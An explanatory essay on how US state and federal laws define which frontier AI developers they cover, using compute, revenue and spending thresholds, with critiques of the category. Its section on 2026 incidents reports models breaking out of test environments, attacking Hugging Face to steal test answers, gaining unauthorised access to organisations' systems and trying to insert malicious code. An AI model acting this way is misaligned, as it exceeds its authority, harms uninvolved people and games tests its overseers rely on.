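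New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, as the Center for Data Innovation notes, but the amendments of March 2026 removed that provision. A law could count the original model's compute toward the distilled model's total. This would work when a company distils its own models, but a company that distils a competitor's model usually doesn't know how much compute the original used.

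Open-weight models create a related problem. One developer could publish a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and another could download it and train it with 2 × 10^25 more, taking the total over the American threshold. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this and suggested light requirements for anyone publishing a model within a factor of 10 or 100 of the threshold.

Better algorithms are probably the most serious problem, because they affect every developer. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, what took 10^26 FLOP in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026. A fixed American threshold would miss models with the abilities it was meant to catch. McCandlish said that much of the recent progress had come from algorithms rather than larger training runs, and that this progress could speed up as AI does more of the research.

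Some proposed international agreements would have governments monitor the largest computing clusters, on the assumption that nobody could build the most dangerous models elsewhere. In a discussion of these proposals, backslashN concluded, more worryingly, that if leading models need less than 10^26 FLOP, smaller clusters that nobody monitors may soon be enough to build such models.

The United States has had trouble with a computing threshold before. In the 1990s it restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many operations they could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, and the Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and *Legal Considerations* describes the controls as ineffective at best for several years. Cheaper chips can likewise bring more and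 more harmless AI models above a training-compute threshold, while better algorithms let dangerous ones stay below it.

One response is to lower the compute threshold. McCandlish said that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and that since June 2026 it had recommended 10^25 for large developers. The lower threshold would cover more Claude models, and Anthropic expected it to affect the company more than most of its competitors. McCandlish argued that relying only on 10^26 had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules.

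Anderljung and colleagues had suggested using a formula that would automatically lower the threshold as new models got better results from the same compute. A developer could still look up the threshold before training. But somebody would have to choose the tests used in the formula, and a poor choice could make the threshold fall too quickly or hardly at all.

### A threshold tied to the largest training run

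Another kind of compute threshold rises with the largest training run so far. It might cover every new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as that run. Kumar and Manning call this a "frontier-connected" threshold, and their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year between 2025 and 2028, with a likely range of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan for that, whereas the number of new models above a fixed threshold grows every year. Epoch AI similarly defines a "frontier model" in its database as one that was among the top ten in training compute when it came out.

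When Grok-3 held the record with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold of a tenth of the record was 4.6 × 10^25. If the record grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's median forecast, the threshold would be about 2.1 × 10^26 after one year and 9.7 × 10^26 after two. After about a year and a half, a new model trained with as much compute as Grok-3 would fall below the threshold.

Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run would keep the category small, but it makes little sense if the purpose is to identify dangerous models. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to build one, so a threshold based on danger should fall over time, while one tied to the largest run rises. A developer with unusually good algorithms would also be the first to be exempt. If a competitor trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26, and a Claude model trained with 1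 × 10^26 FLOP would be exempt even if it were the more capable of the two.

A rising threshold also depends on information that companies keep secret. A developer would need to know the size of everyone else's largest training run, unless a government collected the figures privately and announced a new threshold once a year.

Kaplan would rather combine several measures than rely on one number. IT之家 lists capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research, outside auditors working inside the companies, and a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor. The last three would require a regulator to examine how the company works as well as its models.

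## Frontier as a kind of company

A law about how AI companies manage danger can also define whom it covers by features of the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed applying frontier rules to developers based on their size, measured for example by yearly research spending. It called this approach entity-based regulation. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published the paper in July 2025. Dean Ball co-wrote it before joining the White House's science and technology office, and by November 2026 he worked at OpenAI, which any such rule would presumably cover.

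They had in mind the five to ten American firms that spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on the most advanced general-purpose systems. They left out narrow programs, such as those that process insurance claims, and took no position on how strict the rules should be.

### Why an AI developer might resemble a bank

American law regulates drugs mostly product by product. Developing a drug takes a long time, the process changes little from year to year, and once a pill has left the factory the manufacturer can rarely make it more dangerous. Financial regulation focuses more on the institution, and often bases its duties on its size. A bank provides its services continuously, so a failure in its procedures can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight.

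Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that AI developers are more like banks. A developer runs its models for customers every day, keeps changing them, and has to defend them against new attacks. In a jailbreak, a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a place such as a web page, and an AI agent that reads the page follows them and may give away its user's private data. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses depend on one system, such attacks could do great harm even if the model couldn't help anyone build a weapon.

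The comparison works less well for open-weight models. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it can't recall or repair the copies, much as a drug company can't change a pill that someone has already bought. The most important decision is then whether to release that model, and a product-by-product rule could address that decision directly.

### Risks that belong to no single model

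Some of the dangers in the paper have little to do with any model's properties. A foreign government could steal an unpublished training method and use it to build its own powerful models. An employee could sabotage the systems that keep a company's models under control. Managers could quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent such things.

Other risks come from combining models. Suppose a company has a very capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such information. Each might be tolerable alone, but the agent could use the weaker model's information. A company could also run hundreds of small models together, none of them large enough to meet a compute threshold. And if it used an untrustworthy model to train new models or watch for intruders, the problem could spread to systems that had been safe.

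Rules about models also have to define what counts as a new model, which is hard because developers constantly adjust models, combine them and add software around them. If every new model requires a safety report, the definition can be so broad that each small change requires one, or so narrow that major changes go unreported. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a company report at regular intervals on everything it was training, storing or running, and also before any decision likely to raise capability or risk substantially. This avoids having to define a new model, but someone still has to decide what counts as a substantial increase.

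Another advantage of a company-based criterion, such as size, is that it covers developers whether or not they test their models for dangerous abilities. If a law applied only to developers whose models had shown such abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

### The billion-dollar trigger

The paper's sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on qualifying research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend more than that in the current one. Research qualifies if it is work on advanced models trained on extensive, varied data, with the "express or foreseeable aim" of matching or surpassing typical human thinking across many tasks.

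The first part revives some of the old "AGI lab" label, but the word "foreseeable" means that a company can't exempt itself just by denying that it has such a goal. Without the reference to plans, a new company could raise $3 billion in January, spend it all by December and remain exempt all year.

Ball and Ramakrishnan offered the figure only as an illustration. A law could use another amount, count only spending on computing, or combine spending with a test of the company's models. They expected any such threshold to need fewer updates than one based on models, because the group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their products. Legislators would also find a company's spending easier to follow than its algorithms. A high threshold would spare startups and let regulators with few technical staff concentrate on a few firms.

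A company could try to avoid the threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. American law already has ways to deal with this, such as banking regulation's tests of common control, and the move would be conspicuous in such a small industry. Ball and Ramakrishnan took more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities might spread to cheap models from small developers. They conceded that rules for large companies might then be inadequate, and that they had no very good answer for what those rules would miss. They still thought the leading developers would need special rules, because their systems would pose new risks first.

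In 2025 comments, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) preferred to start with compute thresholds, combined with other measures, rather than thresholds based on the developer, at least for the time being. It wanted a measure that was clear, verifiable and correlated with risk. Spending is probably a weaker guide than compute to what any one model can do, since a company can spend a billion dollars on salaries and failed experiments. But it is a better guide to how much frontier research the company does overall.

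Ball and Ramakrishnan also described a compromise in which training one very large model brings a company under the law, which then regulates the company's conduct more broadly. They thought this could be a sensible intermediate step. California adopted something close to it two months later.

### What SB 53 requires

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its definitions, which CounselStack reproduces, build on one another:

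1. A foundation model has essentially its usual meaning.
2. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model.
3. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or started to train one.
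4. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The third definition applies as soon as training starts if the developer intends to use enough compute. In the fourth, an affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it. A large company's revenue therefore counts toward a startup's total if the company buys the startup, but usually not if it buys only a minority stake.

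Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a serious act without meaningful human oversight, such as a cyberattack or anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

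The table follows the account in the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

| Duty or penalty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report | Yes | Yes, including the results of safety assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The same |
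| Inform employees of their rights and not punish whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from using its own models internally | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Smaller frontier developers thus must publish and report, but only large ones face the penalty for failing to do so. Even for a company that barely counts as large, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The risk of embarrassment or lost sales may be a stronger reason to comply.

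SB 53 only partly adopts the idea of regulating companies. It gives heavier duties to frontier developers with high revenue, but a company of any size has none of these duties if it has never started a training run above 10^26 operations. The law's list of critical safety incidents also focuses on frontier models and leaves out the theft of a training method, one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's main examples. The theft of a model's parameters counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a leading model without causing a reportable incident under that clause.

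### How the revenue threshold reached $500 million

SB 53 at first defined a "large developer" by compute alone. In July 2025 a California Assembly committee added a requirement of $100 million in annual revenue, to avoid burdening smaller startups. The bill's transparency and safety duties then applied only to developers that met both conditions. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, identified only two at that stage.

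By September the legislature had raised the figure to $500 million. An analysis for the California Assembly describes this as one of several changes that narrowed the bill in response to its opponents. Another removed the independent audits due to start in 2030.

The final law is broader in one respect, though. Under the version with the $100 million threshold, a startup with almost no revenue could train an enormous model without publishing a report. It now has to publish one and report serious incidents, because the lower tier has no revenue test. A company earning $300 million benefited from the change, since it no longer has to publish a framework.

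The legislature also struck out the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Instead, the California Department of Technology must report every year from 2027 on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The department can only make recommendations, and the legislature would have to pass another bill and the governor sign it to change either threshold, so a 2027 recommendation probably wouldn't affect any company before 2028. The attorney general could have acted faster, but companies would have had less certainty, and an elected official would have had considerable power over which of them to regulate.

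### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally combined a compute test with a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the amendments of March 2026 replaced this with California's wording. The law's dollar threshold therefore now applies to a company's revenue rather than a model's training cost. Illinois used matching definitions in SB 315.

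The three laws still differ in what they require. The reporting deadlines and penalties in the table come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and the dates for New York and Illinois come from Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | January 2027 | Annual audits begin in 2028 |
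| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit of large developers | Optional | Optional | Compulsory |

New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to keep an up-to-date record of their ownership and business details with a state agency. This should help officials apply a threshold that combines the revenue of related companies.

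*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that legislators had added outside evaluation to both SB 53 and the RAISE Act and later removed it. Illinois kept its audit requirement. CSIS concluded that the strictest state bills had generally failed, while those closer to what companies already did had become law. This helps to explain the high revenue threshold. A law that requires the largest developers to publish the kind of safety framework most of them already have will meet less resistance than one that requires the same of a startup.

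### Disagreements about the threshold

The technology trade group CCIA objected that SB 53 and the RAISE Act "inappropriately focus on large developers" and overlook the models of smaller ones. It added that other companies can make a model less safe by modifying it after release. The objection suits the industry's largest companies, because a rule that reached more small firms would spread the burden beyond them. But Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledged the same weakness.

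The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) took the opposite view. It deliberately limited its plan for federal rules to "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers" because, it argued, the most salient risks are concentrated there.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions a different worry, that thresholds create a "regulatory cliff". A company whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million has to publish a framework and becomes liable to penalties the following year. Few companies would turn away customers to avoid publishing a document. They would be more tempted to stay below a threshold if crossing it meant having auditors permanently on the premises.

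In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered an expert group to recommend ways to strengthen California's AI safety laws. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the order raises the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

Two think tanks reviewed the state laws that autumn. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, supports compulsory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This argument about companies' duties also bears on which companies to cover. If the main duty is to publish information, covering a company unnecessarily does limited harm, and missing one mostly means losing the information it would have published.

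The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer, addresses coverage more directly, listing "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It describes the law mainly as a way to gather evidence while trusting companies to design their own precautions and giving officials the means to check them. On this view, the best threshold would cover the companies that know most about new risks, which might include a small laboratory with an unusual method. A revenue threshold wouldn't identify such a laboratory, but the lower tier might if the laboratory's model were large enough.

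Anthropic's proposal to lower the compute threshold to 10^25, but only for large developers, would make company size matter more. Many models would meet the compute threshold, so which of their developers had duties would depend on revenue.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has considered a version with more tiers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first released a broad draft called the Great American AI Act, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on 4 June. The draft kept the 10^26 threshold but, unlike the state laws, exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less from even the lightest duties.

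In July they moved the frontier provisions from the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, argued that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of those below it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the duties.

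| Tier | Test | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an independent audit every year; register with the government; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
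| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed organisation to assess its safety continuously |

The federal bill is closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal than the state laws are, because it counts spending. A billion dollars over 36 months averages $333 million a year, a third of their figure. The revenue condition for the large tier averages less than $17 million a year, compared with California's $500 million, so the bill would place many fast-growing startups in its large tier well before California's law would.

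But a developer must meet both conditions, so a laboratory that spends billions and sells almost nothing stays in the lowest tier. Revenue tests are usually meant to protect companies that can't afford to comply. A company with a billion dollars to spend on AI can afford an auditor, so the revenue condition seems only to exempt well-funded laboratories that have no product yet.

The bill defines AI development spending as money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. The money counts whether the company records it as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years, so a company can't avoid the threshold by choosing one accounting treatment over the other. The bill uses the broad definition of AI in an existing federal law, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan would have counted only research on very general models. An established firm could therefore reach a billion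 dollars partly by developing advertising or recommendation software.

The definition of an affiliate may contain a mistake. It covers only control through an intermediary, so a parent company that owns a developer directly might fall outside it. California's definition covers both direct and indirect control.

The yearly audit of a large developer checks whether it has followed its own framework. The licensed organisation that a very large developer must hire would judge whether the framework and precautions are good enough, by the standard that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would have access to unredacted records at any time. The June draft would have required all large frontier developers to hire licensed verifiers, so the additional tier limits this most demanding duty to fewer companies.

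The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict or suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if its developer is small enough to be in the lowest tier. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding of danger.

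### Thresholds that can only rise

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. Any change would take effect at least 180 days after the final regulation was published.

For the dollar amounts, this makes some sense. Inflation and the rising cost of AI development would gradually bring more companies above a fixed figure, and the official could raise the figure to compensate. But improving algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold over time. The bill requires the official to consider advances in algorithms, and to set each threshold where it best separates developers whose activities present catastrophic risk from those whose activities don't. Yet if the evidence showed that 10^26 was too high, only Congress could lower it.

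A company has to be a frontier developer before its revenue and spending count toward the upper tiers, so one that spent $20 billion without starting a training run above 10^26 would be in none of the three tiers.

### Where the bill stands

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to its science committee and its energy and commerce committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

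The July version of the bill, aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covered. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would leave more protective state laws in force, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later. She had not yet released the full text. If the change becomes law, California could presumably lower its own compute threshold even though the federal regulator couldn't.

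If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the new Congress. The law firm Crowell & Moring's forecast, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), finds bipartisan support for mandatory frontier safety rules but considers their scope and timing uncertain while a Republican is in the White House.

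## The case against the category

Some critics deny that the most advanced AI needs a category of its own, whether that category is defined by rank, compute or revenue. They often combine three claims: that the word "frontier" misleads people, that nobody can say where the frontier begins, and that rules should apply to uses of AI rather than to models or their developers. These claims are independent, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

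### What the word suggests

Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, urged people to reject the term "frontier AI". According to the summary in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, Helfrich argues that the term hypes something hypothetical and draws attention away from the harms that AI already causes. Schuett mentions the criticism in one sentence but still uses the term.

The fullest attack on the metaphor is *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, by Sanders and Schneier (2024), a data scientist and a security expert. It begins with Frederick Jackson Turner, the historian who in 1893 explained the American character by westward expansion. From the 1980s, historians such as Patricia Nelson Limerick replied that white settlers had used the idea of a frontier to justify taking what they wanted. Sanders and Schneier think it could serve AI companies in the same way.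 They compare AI developers, who train models on copyrighted work in the hope that the law won't catch up, to gold miners in 1840s California, who trespassed on public land and still got to keep the minerals. They add that growth on a frontier can seem harmless because the harm falls on other people. Their example is the Kenyan workers whom OpenAI paid little more than a dollar an hour to process training data, including descriptions of murder and child abuse.

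These are serious complaints about how companies behave, but it is unclear how much the word contributes to the problem. A developer could pay the same wages if its product were called a "highly capable foundation model". The remedies that Sanders and Schneier propose, such as publicly owned AI and limits on corporate profits, don't depend on the word either. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* argues that metaphors can influence policy agendas and how well laws work. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the effect of the frontier metaphor.

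*Bigger, Better, and Shinier* (Jernite, 2026) argues that talk of a single frontier implies that bigger models are better and that a few companies must build them. Developers also compete to make models cheaper to train, faster, smaller or more open. One of Yacine Jernite's examples is a Tencent model with only 1.8 billion parameters that was among the best at machine translation. A hospital translating leaflets might be better off with that model than with one at the top of a general ranking, yet by most definitions the Tencent model is nowhere near the frontier. Jernite works for the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which benefits when people pay attention to small open models, but he is right that the word "frontier" misleads in this respect.

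### Present harms and hypothetical ones

Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who took part in the 2023 Bletchley summit, complained beforehand that the British government had let the industry set the agenda. He called the risks under discussion "mostly imaginary" in a post that Making Science Public (2023) reproduced. He also credited OpenAI with coining "frontier AI", although Turck had used the phrase in 2018.

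The harms that such critics want governments to address first include wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination, all named in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticizes governments for convening frontier-AI taskforces while the laws that protect workers from algorithmic surveillance grow less adequate. The argument has also come from within the industry. Swoboda and colleagues (2025) list Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, among the people who have made it, alongside the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell.

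The argument works only if attention to catastrophic risks takes attention away from present harms. That may be true of a two-day summit, where the hosts have to choose a subject, but it is less obviously true of legislation. The EU put rules for hiring software and rules for the most capable models into the same act. In the United States, legislators in at least a dozen states had proposed bills on algorithmic discrimination by mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, and California passed SB 53 that September. Legislators might have done more about discrimination if nobody had raised catastrophic risks, but the critics would need to show that.

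The case against the category also depends on the catastrophic risks being too speculative to deserve the attention they get. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends anticipating the effects of frontier AI, but only in futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now. That limit would exclude much of the talk about superintelligence, but would still allow people to ask what a model that is good at hacking might do with an internet connection.

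### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of the company's servers during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test (Wakefield, *Frontier Panic*, 2026). OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later explained that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. It disclosed a fourth case in September.

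The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, deliberately gave models internet access and turned off some of their safety filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 such cases. In the worst one, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

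In 2023, policy researchers listed cyberattacks and actions outside human control among the main dangers associated with frontier models. Both have now happened on a small scale to organisations uninvolved in the tests. The description "mostly imaginary" was defensible in 2023 but no longer fits these two risks.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about catastrophes. None caused harm close to the scale that California's law calls catastrophic, and they don't show whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. All the Claude models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. In Anthropic's four cases, the models also had some evidence that their targets weren't real.

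The frequency of such behaviour is also hard to estimate. Anthropic first searched 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access during a cyber test, and missed the fourth case. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no more, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. Many of those runs may never have given the model a chance to attack anyone, so four cases in 481 million may understate the risk. AISI's 19 cases in 122 runs come from unusually permissive tests, so they probably overstate the risk in ordinary use.

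Wakefield, writing nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, thought the public reaction had become a panic, with some people calling for a full shutdown of AI development. Someone can agree with that and still think the attack on Hugging Face was a real harm. The division between present and frontier harms is also becoming less useful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers eight months of attempts to use Claude for scams, surveillance and influence operations, as well as biological misuse. Surveillance is on the critics' list of present harms, and people were attempting it with a leading developer's models.

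### Where the frontier begins

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* groups the definitions by what they rely on: capability compared with other models, capability combined with danger, training compute, or a mixture of capability, size and compute. It also lists Helfrich's view, under "hype", although Helfrich is criticizing the term rather than offering a way to identify a model. The framework reports this criticism but doesn't base its own proposals on it.

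*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* makes the boundary even less definite. It rejects fixed thresholds and says that the frontier also depends on a system's tools, permissions and operating environment. This makes sense as an account of risk, since the Claude models in Anthropic's tests could not have reached anyone's systems without an internet connection. But the same model might then count as frontier AI when it runs unsupervised on a company's network and not when it answers questions in a chat window.

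The critics are right that the category has no natural boundary. This is a good reason to distrust claims like "frontier AI is dangerous" when the writer hasn't said which models they cover. It is a weaker objection to a statute, because legislators can create a boundary where none exists, as they do with speed limits. A compute threshold is reasonably clear even if it is in the wrong place. California's threshold may well be in the wrong place, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has argued, but that is a reason to change the number or add another test.

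### A view from India

The Indian framework, written at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, raises a more practical objection, that most buyers of AI should not start from the frontier. It describes India's debate as swinging between copying the enormous US and Chinese training programmes and depending on foreign models with a local interface.

They propose that a public agency first write down what a task requires, then ask whether a simple rule or a paper form would be enough. If the task needs AI, the agency should choose the smallest model that meets the requirement with a safety margin, and test it in Indian languages, on cheap phones and over poor connections. They also suggest recording every case where an agency used a frontier model when a smaller one would have been enough, so that the government can add up the money spent, energy used and data exposed. A model's international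 ranking helps little with any of these steps.

However, the frugal approach still depends on someone building frontier models. The framework recommends distillation as a way to get capable small models, and acknowledges that their abilities come from large ones. It also cites OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, as evidence for dividing hard problems into smaller ones. The main effort used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, or about 880,000 agent-hours. About 100 agents solved a related problem in roughly 50 hours, using under 1% as many agent-hours. But OpenAI's agents did both jobs, so the comparison supports using frontier AI sparingly rather than doing without it.

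On security, the framework considers the cyber threats that model developers have revealed to be universal. It advises India to adopt defences developed elsewhere and focus its own efforts on risks specific to India. India could follow this advice while California and the EU kept regulating the developers of the largest models.

### Regulating uses

The third claim is that the law should ignore the frontier and regulate what people do with AI. An article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which AI-Radar summarised, argues that licences for models and restrictions on open weights can't work because anyone can copy a released model at almost no cost, and that the rules would burden honest companies while others got around them. The article instead proposes heavier duties for riskier deployments. The duties for an ordinary consumer chatbot would include transparency.

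Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur quoted by Willison (2024), said that the maker of a model, like the maker of a web browser or word processor, can't ensure that nobody will use it to do harm. He argued that if the law made developers liable for such harm, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to build general-purpose tools. Howard would regulate applications in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. The investment firm a16z, which funds startups, also wants rules on harmful uses and argues that rules on development would give large companies another advantage.

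Consumer advocates reach a similar position, but they do so because they want more regulation. In *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, written for two American advocacy groups, Williams and Winters (2025) argue that each law should name a type of technology, a setting or a harm. Nobody applies the same rules to children's bicycles and airliners just because both are vehicles. Williams and Winters would make it a crime to create or distribute deepfake sexual images of people without their consent, ban chatbots from conducting therapy, and require developers to test automated decision systems for accuracy and bias before anyone uses or sells them.

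They object to the catch-all word "AI", and their reasoning partly supports a frontier category. They complain that grouping new technologies with unknown risks together with older systems whose harms are well documented confuses legislators. A law limited to the most advanced models avoids that confusion. Their testing rule would also apply to developers before any use.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules on use can burden far more firms than rules on a few developers. Their main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to things such as jobs, loans or healthcare. The term "decision" was so broad that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have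 needed an assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business in this position, and although by their own account the bill exempted small businesses, a medium-sized one would still have had the problem.

This is a good argument against sweeping rules on use, but a ban on deepfake sexual images would place no burden on an ordinary employer. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules on use may be justified.

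Their other reply, which is harder to answer, is that if a model learns during training to deceive people, its users usually can't detect this or do much about it, and they may be the ones it deceives. Rules for users would be little help against a model that tried to blackmail them. The incidents of 2026 support this. The OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face had no customers yet, so there was no deployment for a regulator to classify. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that AISI concluded harm can arise without deliberate misuse, when agents in research settings exceed their authority.

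Use-based regulation could cover testing by counting it as a use. But that rule would apply mainly to developers and would need to be stricter for models that are better at hacking, which would make it much like a frontier law. Rules on use therefore can't replace rules on development, though they are the obvious way to deal with a biased hiring program or a chatbot posing as a therapist.

The point about copying is strongest for open-weight models, because once people have downloaded one, a regulator can do little except punish harmful uses and help potential victims defend themselves. *Frontier AI Regulation* conceded in 2023 that regulating developers is easier while only a handful can afford to build frontier models, and that if millions of people could, governments might need to put more effort into regulating use and protecting against attacks. Better algorithms keep reducing the cost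 of reaching a given level of ability, so the case for regulating uses should grow stronger for abilities that only the leading models had a few years earlier.

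## Which developers the definitions catch, and whom they favour

Four invented developers make it easier to compare the definitions:

- A is a new laboratory with no revenue. It spends $2 billion a year and has trained one of the world's best models with 3 × 10^26 FLOP.
- B is an established firm with $50 billion in yearly revenue. It spends $4 billion a year on AI, but its best model, trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, is 18 months behind the leaders.
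- C is a small firm that distilled a competitor's model. Its own model took only 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and is nearly as good as the leaders'.
- D is a leading laboratory with $20 billion in yearly revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It has spent well over $10 billion on AI in the past three years.

The table applies the Frontier Model Forum's twelve-month comparison, the EU's presumption above 10^25 FLOP, California's SB 53, the July text of the FRONTIER Act, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's suggested trigger of $1 billion in yearly research spending. New York and Illinois would classify the four developers the same way California does.

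| Developer | Forum's test | EU presumption | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | $1 billion spending trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: new laboratory, no revenue | Frontier | Covered | Smaller frontier developer | Lowest tier | Covered |
| B: established firm, lagging model | Not frontier | Covered, but could dispute it | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, if enough of the spending goes on very general models |
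| C: small firm, distilled model | Frontier | Not covered, unless the Commission designates it | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| D: leading laboratory | Frontier | Covered | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer | Covered |

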